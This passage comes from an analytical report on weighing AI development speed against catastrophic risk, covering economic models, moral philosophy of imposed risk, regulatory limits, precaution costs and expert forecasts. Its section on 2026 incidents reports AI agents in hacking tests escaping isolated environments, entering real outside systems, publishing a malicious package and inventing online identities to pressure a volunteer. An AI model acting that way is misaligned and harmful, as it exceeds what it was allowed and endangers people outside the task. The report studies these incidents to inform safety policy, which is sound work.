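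A trial can still miss harms that develop slowly, and Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting short-run effects differ from long-run ones. The trial's lessons also have to apply to the full release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single company's decision to adopt AI and separates learning in a pilot, which favours adopting in stages, from learning in full production, which favours deploying immediately. But production experience may be of little use if it applies only to a system that the company soon has to replace.

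### Keeping withdrawal possible

The ability to withdraw a system can be worth as much as information about its dangers. In the sector with 4.5 percent growth, adopting becomes better than waiting if the probability of being unable to switch back falls from 50 percent to below about 41 percent. A hospital might lower that probability by keeping its old software running and its staff trained to use it. These backups cost money, and a developer or customer in a hurry may drop them first.

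Gans also recommends funding several different approaches to AI, so there is an alternative if the leading one proves harmful. He compares this with nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons left later reactors less safe and less efficient.

Reducing the damage AI can do, for example through better cyber-defences, makes adoption more attractive overall but makes it less urgent to find out how harmful AI is. Gans finds that when a system can be withdrawn and only use reveals the harm, investing in limiting damage weakens the case for adopting early to learn.

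### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that learns about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. Both can be necessary, because some side effects appear only after many people have used a product for a long time.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company is keener to expand than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

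A limit works better than a fixed schedule because the company can still go more slowly. If a company that is too eager to expand holds back, it has probably learned something that would make society want to hold back too. The regulator should therefore not penalise a company for staying below the limit.

The result holds for every way the company might learn, but it doesn't determine what limit a regulator should set. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question open, along with who should decide and how to enforce the decision. They also consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, since more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a lot. Their point is fair for the systems built since then, but that experience is weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

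### Why a race destroys the value of waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a company in the sector with 4.5 percent growth would bear 130 of the 150 in yearly damage. Its expected loss from a year's use is then about 17 instead of 37, so it adopts at once. A tax of 20 a year on using the technology would make it wait.

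Companies may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which might therefore be among the first to use it. A single tax rate for every sector can't correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors where AI could do little damage decide freely whether to adopt it, while barring its use in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe.

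Competition adds a cost to waiting that is unrelated to the technology's value to society. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* subtracts this cost from the value of both waiting and running a pilot. In the opening example, suppose one company received all the gains and bore all the losses, but would lose 120 in business to a rival if it waited a year. Waiting would be worth 40 to the company and adopting immediately would be worth 42, so it would adopt immediately. Waiting would still be worth 160 to society, because the 120 only moves from one company to another.

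## Whether a greater total justifies imposing the risk

Even if skipping a precaution is expected to raise total welfare, a developer who skips it endangers people who had no say in the decision, and many philosophers deny that a greater total is enough to justify imposing that risk.

One example helps compare their arguments. An AI company has a system that can design a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a day. A 90-day safety test would delay the cure, and 90,000 people would die in the meantime. Skipping the test would add a 1 in 100,000 chance that the system kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80,000 lives, so skipping the test saves 10,000 lives on average.

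### The case for accepting the gamble

Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces. They would skip the test if only people alive today count. Their best argument is that people also die because of caution. The 90,000 patients will almost certainly die if the company runs the test, whereas the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Bostrom points out, in reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, only more slowly.

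People already accept some deadly technologies because the benefits outweigh the harm. Electricity exposes each person in Britain to about a 1 in a million risk of death per year, according to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide by the country's Health and Safety Executive. But it saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

Expected values are easiest to defend when a society takes many separate gambles, because the gains and losses even out. But no later gain can make up for extinction. If companies skipped 1,000 tests like the one in the example, they could save about 90 million patients, with a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. A utilitarian can answer that each gamble is favourable, however many times it is repeated. But anyone who accepts the rule for one test also has to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction from 1,000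 of them.

### Existing people and future people

The example counts only people alive now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a billion years ahead of it.

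With today's population, the war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more people than the war that kills 99 percent. Those deaths are 1 percent of the loss if only the living count, but if everyone who could live later counts too, the loss is far greater and those deaths are a small part of it.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this reasoning to the settlement of space. He estimated that the group of galaxies around our own has about 10 trillion stars and could support 10 billion people around each, so every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. He nevertheless put safety ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years,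 which is 1 percent of a billion years.

By the same arithmetic, bringing that whole future one year closer justifies an added extinction risk of at most one in a billion. Jones's formula, which discounts the future, allowed between 0.1 and 0.7 percent for a year's head start. In the cure example, if the company counts just one later generation of 8 billion people, the expected loss from skipping the test doubles to 160,000 lives, which makes the test worth running.

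The one-in-a-billion figure depends on humanity surviving all other dangers. If those dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of causing human extinction each year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and a year's head start would justify a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Advanced AI might also reduce those dangers, as Bostrom notes in his 2026 paper on timing. Someone who cares about the distant future would then have to compare the risk of extinction from faster AI development with the risk from other dangers during a slower one, and moving faster could be safer.

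A different reply is that people who never come into existence don't miss anything. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. *Astronomical Waste* adds that almost any large decision changes who is born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs, so our choices make hardly any future individual better or worse off. On this view, extinction is bad because it takes about 40 years, on average, from each living person. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who hold this view should balance speed against safety, since some people already alive might live to enjoy the results.

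The person-affecting view implies that if everyone became infertile but lived happily to old age, there would be little to regret in the end of humanity. Most people would call that outcome a catastrophe. People alive today also care about what comes after them, so even a planner who serves only the living has a reason to protect the future. Someone who doubts Bostrom's 10 million years can still give later generations enough weight to require the test.

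### Who gains and who bears the risk

A total also leaves out who gains and who loses. Suppose skipping a test earns a company's shareholders $50 billion and imposes an expected loss of $40 billion on everyone else. The total rises by $10 billion, although almost everyone is worse off. Economists sometimes reply that the shareholders could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. That is a good argument for a tax or for liability, but the people at risk get no compensation if the shareholders keep the money.

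Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that they should want superintelligence sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose in a disaster and more to gain from a success, and many of them would die before a safer launch.

Suppose a launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each person 30 more years of life.

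| | Years left without the launch | Expected years with the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| 75-year-old | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The launch lowers the total by 5 years, so a utilitarian would refuse it. A prioritarian who gives the older person's years double weight would count a gain of 20 years against a loss of 15 and accept it.

The result depends on what makes a person badly off. If people are badly off when they have few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come earlier. If people are badly off when their total lifespan is short, Bostrom expects the same result in rich countries, where children can expect longer lives than people who are now around 80. He is less sure about poor countries, because many children there die young.

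Some people think instead that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. If so, the old have almost nothing to gain, and the young, who have yet to reach 70, have a strong claim to a safer launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people are really objecting to the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

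Bostrom's argument works only if the badly off receive the benefits. If new treatments went to rich countries first, the poor would run the same risk for a smaller gain. His paper leaves out both how countries would share the benefits and the extra profits and glory that developers might earn.

He also gives priority to people who are badly off before the launch, but a prioritarian could instead give priority to those who end up badly off. If the launch in the table fails, the 20-year-old dies at 20 and the 75-year-old at 75. The younger person ends up much worse off, and a prioritarian who gave that loss extra weight could reject the launch.

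### Consent and rights

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient chooses the operation. A surgeon who operated on someone without asking would do wrong even if the odds were good. Defenders of individual rights object that the AI company likewise imposes a risk on people without their consent, which they consider wrong regardless of total welfare.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before a person may impose that risk. If any chance of harm counts as a violation, nobody may drive a car, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. But if only harm that is sure to happen counts, a man may point a revolver loaded with one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger, because the stranger will probably survive.

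One solution is to permit risky acts if whoever takes the risk pays for any damage. Nozick objected that people would live in fear of accidents, and those who were afraid but unharmed would get no compensation. He also objected that payment that only covers the damage would leave all the gain with the person who took the risk. He therefore accepted that a community may ban some dangerous acts, but he thought it should compensate people the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive.

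The company would have to compensate everyone for the risk of extinction in advance, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid afterward. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, compensation for a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would be $100 a person, or about $34 billion for the whole United States. For a 1 percent risk, it would be $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Even then, some people would refuse the money, and the company can't exempt them from the risk.

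A rule that required everyone's consent to any risk would forbid driving, so philosophers have looked for a right against risk that would still permit it. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of such a right should depend on the person's attitude to risk, because that attitude shows how much they value what the right protects. A cautious person would then have a stronger claim against the company than a gambler. The proposal could guide a doctor with one patient, but it is less helpful for a shared catastrophe, which exposes the cautious person and the gambler to the same danger.

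The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to face risks that others create, but that society may override it when the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. Driving can meet this condition because drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, and even people who don't drive rely on ambulances and deliveries. A risk taken to develop a cure that anyone might need could also meet it. Skipping a test to earn money for shareholders could not, however large the total gain, because most of those at risk would get nothing in return.

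Utilitarians object that this condition lets a few people who would lose out block something that would save many lives. They add that the 90,000 patients didn't consent to the delay either. A defender of rights can answer that the disease would kill the patients, whereas the company would kill the victims of a disaster, and that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. People disagree about how much worse. In this example a small difference is enough, since the test becomes the better choice if a death the company causes counts more than 1.125 times as much as a death it fails to prevent.

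### Justifying the risk to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory that doesn't add up benefits across people. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the rules that permit it. People can object only on their own behalf, so small gains to millions of people can't together outweigh one person's terrible suffering.

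Risk makes the theory hard to apply, because nobody knows beforehand who will suffer. Suppose that skipping a test brings each person $150 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which is equivalent to a loss of $100 at the same value of life. Everyone's prospects improve by $50, so nobody seems to have grounds to object. But anyone who dies has lost their life so that other people could have $150 each, and could certainly object to that.

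Contractualists disagree about which of these comparisons should decide. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging by people's prospects beforehand. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed, but otherwise the child dies.

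Most parents would choose the riskier vaccine for their own child, even though about 1,000 of the million children would die. Someone who looks only at the victims' losses has to choose the other vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. The same reasoning would rule out most road traffic, since accidents in a large country are certain to kill somebody.

Judging by each person's prospects is still stricter than adding up a total. In the cure example, the average person has about a 1 in 89,000 chance of being saved by the earlier cure, slightly higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a disaster. But suppose a healthy young person has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the disease during those 90 days. Skipping the test raises that person's risk of death, so the company would need a justification other than the average benefit.

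Judging by the victims' losses gives a strange result for extinction. If 8 billion people each ran a separate 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about 80,000 of them would almost certainly die. If they all faced a single catastrophe with the same probability, there would almost certainly be no victims. A contractualist who discounts the victims' losses by the chance that there will be any victims would object much more strongly to the separate risks, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the two wars will think the shared risk deserves the stronger objection. Judging by prospects treats the two cases alike, so it also misses what is special about extinction.

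### Precaution and its own risks

All these arguments took the 1 in 100,000 chance as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that experts' estimates of failure rates for a new type of component need revision much more often than rates engineers know from long experience with a component. An estimate for an unprecedented AI system is at least as uncertain. If the true chance were 1 in 50,000, skipping the test would cause 160,000 expected deaths and save only 90,000 lives.

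Precautionary principles hold that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. At a United Nations conference in 1992, governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A utilitarian could agree with that. Stricter versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. They would require the test in the example, and they might forbid the system forever, because no test can rule out every disaster.

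The usual reply is that precautions create their own risks. HSE gives the example of banning a solvent, which may lead factories to use a more hazardous one. Extracting fumes from a workplace can raise the risk for people who live nearby. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle, applied consistently, would forbid every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid the 90-day test too, since the delay threatens the lives of 90,000 patients.

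A pause in AI development can also backfire by pushing the work into less careful countries or secret military programmes. Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and that enforcing a pause might require a government with alarming powers. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so they are a reason to design a pause carefully but only weak evidence against having one.

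Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on the philosopher John Rawls. People should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when three things are true:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a result that nobody could accept.

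Extinction is clearly an unacceptable result, and estimates of its probability are poor. The dispute is about the gains from faster AI, which a healthy person in a rich country can do without but someone with a fatal disease can't. Bostrom's case for superintelligence amounts to denying that caution guarantees an acceptable outcome, since everyone would still age and die. That objection is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay, which does most people very little harm.

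### Official limits on risk

Some safety regulators weigh costs against benefits only after they have set a limit on the risk to any one person. HSE explains its limit as a matter of equity, on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Its guide objects that cost-benefit analysis by itself sets no upper bound on risk, although society regards some risks as unacceptable. These are the guide's figures for the risk of death:

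| Yearly risk to an individual | HSE's approach |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, whatever the benefits |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

If a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours who each face a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of being killed by it, it kills one of them every five years on average. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so a measure that removed the danger would be worth £200,000 a year. Because HSE favours safety in such comparisons, the operator could refuse the measure only if it cost far more than that. If the risk were 1 in 5,000, it would be above the limit, and the operator would have to reduce it or close the plant, however much the plant earned.

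HSE describes the figures as guidelines. It allows a dangerous activity to continue for exceptional reasons, and it admits that the limits "rarely bite", because most industries are much safer. In 1999–2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work.

These HSE limits make a useful comparison, although HSE did not write them for AI. Jones's planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of 4.9 percent for fast growth, which is 490 times HSE's annual limit for a member of the public. The 0.2 percent that the same formula allows for a one-year head start is 20 times that limit. Bostrom's simple launch rule stops at a risk of 20 percent, or 2,000 times the limit.

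The cure example meets the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, since its risk is 1 in 100,000. But a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would also just meet the limit, even though the expected loss would be 800,000 lives a year.

For a major industrial site, HSE therefore also limits the risk of large accidents, and regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE does not propose this extrapolation, and it warns against applying its figure to very different dangers. Still, a regulator who limits only individual risk would treat the end of humanity the same as 8 billion unrelated fatal accidents, each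 killing one person.

A fixed limit can also forbid something that makes everyone safer. Suppose an AI system adds a yearly risk of death of 2 in 10,000, while its medicines lower each person's risk by 10 in 10,000. A limit below 2 in 10,000 would forbid the system, even though it reduces everyone's net risk by 8 in 10,000. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the net risk to the group that benefits least, but would then have to rely on the company's estimates of the benefits, which the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

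The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the danger from a reactor with the dangers people already face. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. If that risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, a reactor may add 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC set the same proportion for cancer deaths. The NRC notes that its policy statement was not a regulation, but the statement influenced several of the agency's later decisions.

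An earlier proposal was closer to the British approach. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested setting both a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). A plant would have to make further improvements only if they cost less than $1 million for each delayed cancer death they prevented, or $5 million for each early death. The committee also gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. The NRC left the cost-benefit criterion out of its final policy. By then, the committee had become concerned that such calculations would dominate safety decisions.

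In July 2026, the NRC proposed relying more on fixed limits by dropping its requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The requirement is based on the assumption that even the smallest dose adds some risk, which the agency thinks has led to too much caution. In the proposal, the NRC cites global competition in AI, which uses a lot of energy, as one reason for urgency. The dose limits would not change, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), although the NRC could allow exceptions to the public limits case by case. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was not lowering its safety standards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027, as the planned date for the final rule.

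The proposal still requires plants to do some management of doses below the limits. But as that duty weakens, plants that already meet the limit can more often skip cheap precautions, even ones that would raise total welfare. A limit protects individuals from being sacrificed to the total, but regulators still need the basic test to decide how much safer than the limit a plant should be.

### What polls can show about consent

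Nobody can ask 8 billion people for permission, so political decisions have to stand in for individual consent. Britain's limits for nuclear power came partly from an attempt to involve the public. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". He found that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety, and he recommended that HSE publish guidelines for the public to debate.

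In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. These figures offer little support for a developer's claim that the public has silently agreed to more danger in return for speed.

The poll doesn't show what risk people would accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs, and might still take a 1 in 100,000 risk for a cure they need. A majority also can't consent on behalf of everyone else, and that would be just as true if 64 percent had wanted AI to go faster. A survey of American adults also leaves out children, future generations and the rest of the world, all of whom have a stake in whether humanity survives.

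Public caution can be reasonable even when experts put it down to ignorance. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose the company's experts put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have made a serious mistake and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000, and the expected loss is about 880,000 lives, nearly ten times the number of patients the earlier cure would save. A member of the public who distrusted the experts that much would be right to want the test, even on utilitarian grounds.

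## Estimating the gain and the added risk

To apply a risk threshold, a regulator needs to estimate the actual risk and how much time or money developers save by omitting precautions. As of late 2026, developers have published a few figures for the cost of precautions, but estimates of the added risk of catastrophe still rest largely on judgment.

### What precautions cost

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, provides one of the few measured cases of a precaution's effect. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the model for anyone to download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model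 had solved 33.3 percent, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

The cuts were meant to lower the hacking score, so the lower score is a loss only if honest users, such as security teams, wanted that ability. A loss of other skills would matter more. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, which suggests the cuts did little harm to its coding, but confirming this would require a coding score for the uncut version. The cuts did hurt Moonshot competitively. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the hacking test, lower than Moonshot's model before the cuts but higher than it afterward.

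Other precautions use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If all of a developer's work needed such monitoring, and progress were proportional to computing power, a developer that skipped it would be 1.2 times as fast. The real advantage is probably smaller. In Gan's race model, doubling the computing power for research makes a company only about 1.23 times as fast, and at that rate an extra 20 percent makes it about 6 percent faster.

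OpenAI also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The next table converts these precautions into the speed advantage from skipping them, assuming an 18-month race for those that take time. It includes the six months that OpenAI once gave its testers for GPT-4. The thresholds use the race model's per-round scoring, which favors speed. V is the value of safe development.

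| Precaution skipped | Speed advantage | Threshold if only developers lose | Threshold if outsiders lose 10V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 1.03 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Monitoring, with Gan's relation between computing power and speed | 1.06 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Monitoring, if speed is proportional to computing power | 1.2 | 17% | 1.8% |
| Six months of testing | 1.5 | 33% | 4.3% |

The speed advantage of 1.5 in most of the earlier examples is therefore high for skipping a single precaution. Even skipping six months of testing gives that large an advantage only if developers can't work on the next model during the tests.

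Developers seldom publish the share of staff or computing power they devote to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but Fortune reported a year later that the team never received that much. Measured delays are also rare. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its models because of its hacking ability.

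Skipping precautions can also slow research. OpenAI's two-week pause was partly a response to an incident in July 2026, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests that lacked some of the company's usual safeguards. The company says the security work that followed brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that delay should be subtracted from the time gained by skipping precautions.

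### Forecasts of catastrophe

Estimates of the danger vary much more than estimates of the cost. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the answers of the audience at a Harvard event about extinction, whose mean beforehand was 50.5 percent. People who come to such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers also worded the question differently.

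Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and says that others are close to zero. Many of these people give no time frame. Some count only extinction, while others also count a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

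The estimated risk can depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

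The basic test requires the added probability of disaster, which none of these figures measures. A survey of total risk can't isolate the risk added by skipping precautions, because each respondent makes unstated assumptions about how careful developers will be.

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest by asking about slow and rapid progress separately. The median expert puts the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. If one company's omissions made the rapid scenario 5 percentage points more likely, and the full 8-point gap applied, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk. But progress can also speed up because of better chips or new ideas, with every precaution in place. The comparison would also miss any danger that an omission adds to a system without speeding up the field.

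Track records don't show whose estimates to trust. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that superforecasters and experts across the tournament's fields had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had done better, accuracy over three years would be weak evidence that it could predict an unprecedented event decades away.

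### Tests that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 provide a different kind of evidence. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models entered four accounts on four outside services in total.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic later found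 a fourth incident in a set of runs that its first search had missed.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

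These cases show that a lapse during development can harm people outside the race before a company has released anything. So the assumption that only the careless developer loses was already wrong in 2026, although the damage was small compared with a catastrophe.

The incidents don't give a probability of catastrophe. They occurred in about 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first search and 1 in 12 at AISI. These rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000 because the models, tasks and safeguards differed. All the models were working on hacking exercises, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

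Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often a break-in grows into a catastrophe, and no data exist on that. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak reassurance. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident only that its probability is below about 3/n. For 141,006 runs, that limit is about 1 in 47,000 per run. At that rate, a million more runs would almost certainly produce a catastrophe, but the evidence is also consistent with a rate of zero.

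After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. With a reduction that large, omitting these safeguards would account for more than 99 percent of the risk of attack from a model running without them. The test covers only one kind of behaviour, but it isolates the effect of the omission by comparing the same model with and without the safeguards, which the expert surveys do not do.

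### Deciding with a poor estimate

A planner who can't measure the disaster risk still has to choose between safe and unsafe development. Suppose the speed advantage is 1.5 and a disaster would cost outsiders 10V, which gives a risk threshold of 4.3 percent. The planner believes the risk is either 1 percent or 20 percent but doesn't know which. Unsafe development is worth 0.385V more than safe development if the risk is 1 percent, and 1.8V less if the risk is 20 percent.

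| Chance that the risk is 20% | Average risk | Expected gain from unsafe development |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | +0.28V |
| 10% | 2.9% | +0.17V |
| 18% | 4.4% | −0.01V |
| 30% | 6.7% | −0.27V |
| 50% | 10.5% | −0.71V |

The planner should reject unsafe development if the higher risk estimate has more than about an 18 percent chance of being right. So even a planner who is 80 percent confident that the risk is only 1 percent should require the precautions.

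The choice depends on the average risk because each added percentage point increases the expected loss by the same amount, 0.115V, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent or from 19 to 20. A planner who is certain that the risk is 4.8 percent should therefore make the same choice as one who sees an 80 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 20 percent. In the second case, the most likely value and the median are both 1 percent, and using that figure would lead to the wrong choice.

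This matters when reading surveys because researchers often report medians. A planner who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, which was three times the median in the 2023 survey. A few extreme answers can dominate a mean, so some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which combines estimates of 1 and 20 percent into 4.8 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the ordinary mean. Whichever method the planner uses to combine the respondents' estimates, the result is the number to compare with the threshold.

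The average is enough only when the decision is made once and cannot be revised. A planner who gives the 20 percent figure a 10 percent chance would go ahead and expect to gain 0.17V. Finding out the true risk first would raise the expected gain by 0.18V, to 0.35V. That increase is more than a third of the most that speed could add, so the planner should fund research into the risk even when the average favours going ahead.

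Estimating the risk over repeated projects also requires more than the average risk per project. If the risk of disaster is known to be 4.8 percent for each project, the chance of completing ten without a disaster is 61 percent. If the risk is either 1 percent for every project or 20 percent for every project, and the average is still 4.8 percent, the chance is 74 percent, because the risk is probably 1 percent for all ten.

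### When rare losses dominate the average

The size of the loss is also uncertain, and even its average can be unstable. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He was concerned with fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size grows that the rarest losses make up much of the average.

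Suppose a disaster always does at least V of harm to outsiders, and the chance that the harm exceeds x times V is 1/x^α. A lower α means a fatter tail.

| α | Median loss | Chance of a loss above 100V | Average loss | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4V | 0.01% | 2V | 14% |
| 1.5 | 1.6V | 0.1% | 3V | 11% |
| 1.1 | 1.9V | 0.6% | 11V | 4% |
| 1.01 | 2V | 1% | 101V | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2V | 1% | No limit | 0% |

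The typical disaster is nearly the same size in the last three rows, but the threshold falls from 4 percent to zero. Studying past disasters would hardly help to tell these cases apart. When α is 1.1, losses above 100V account for 63 percent of the average loss, yet someone who had studied 50 disasters would have a 73 percent chance of never having seen a loss that large.

Weitzman's own result concerns consumption. People with limited data can't rule out a future in which they are almost destitute, and in the usual formulas the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of destitution falls too slowly as the destitution becomes more severe, the expected value of saving a dollar for the future is infinite. Society should then apparently give up nearly everything today to guard against the worst case.

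William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this depends on treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. In Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, that treatment leads to the odd result that cutting a person's consumption to 1 percent of today's level lowers utility from 6 to −93, a loss more than 16 times as great as the loss from death. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck added that the infinite result disappears once the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

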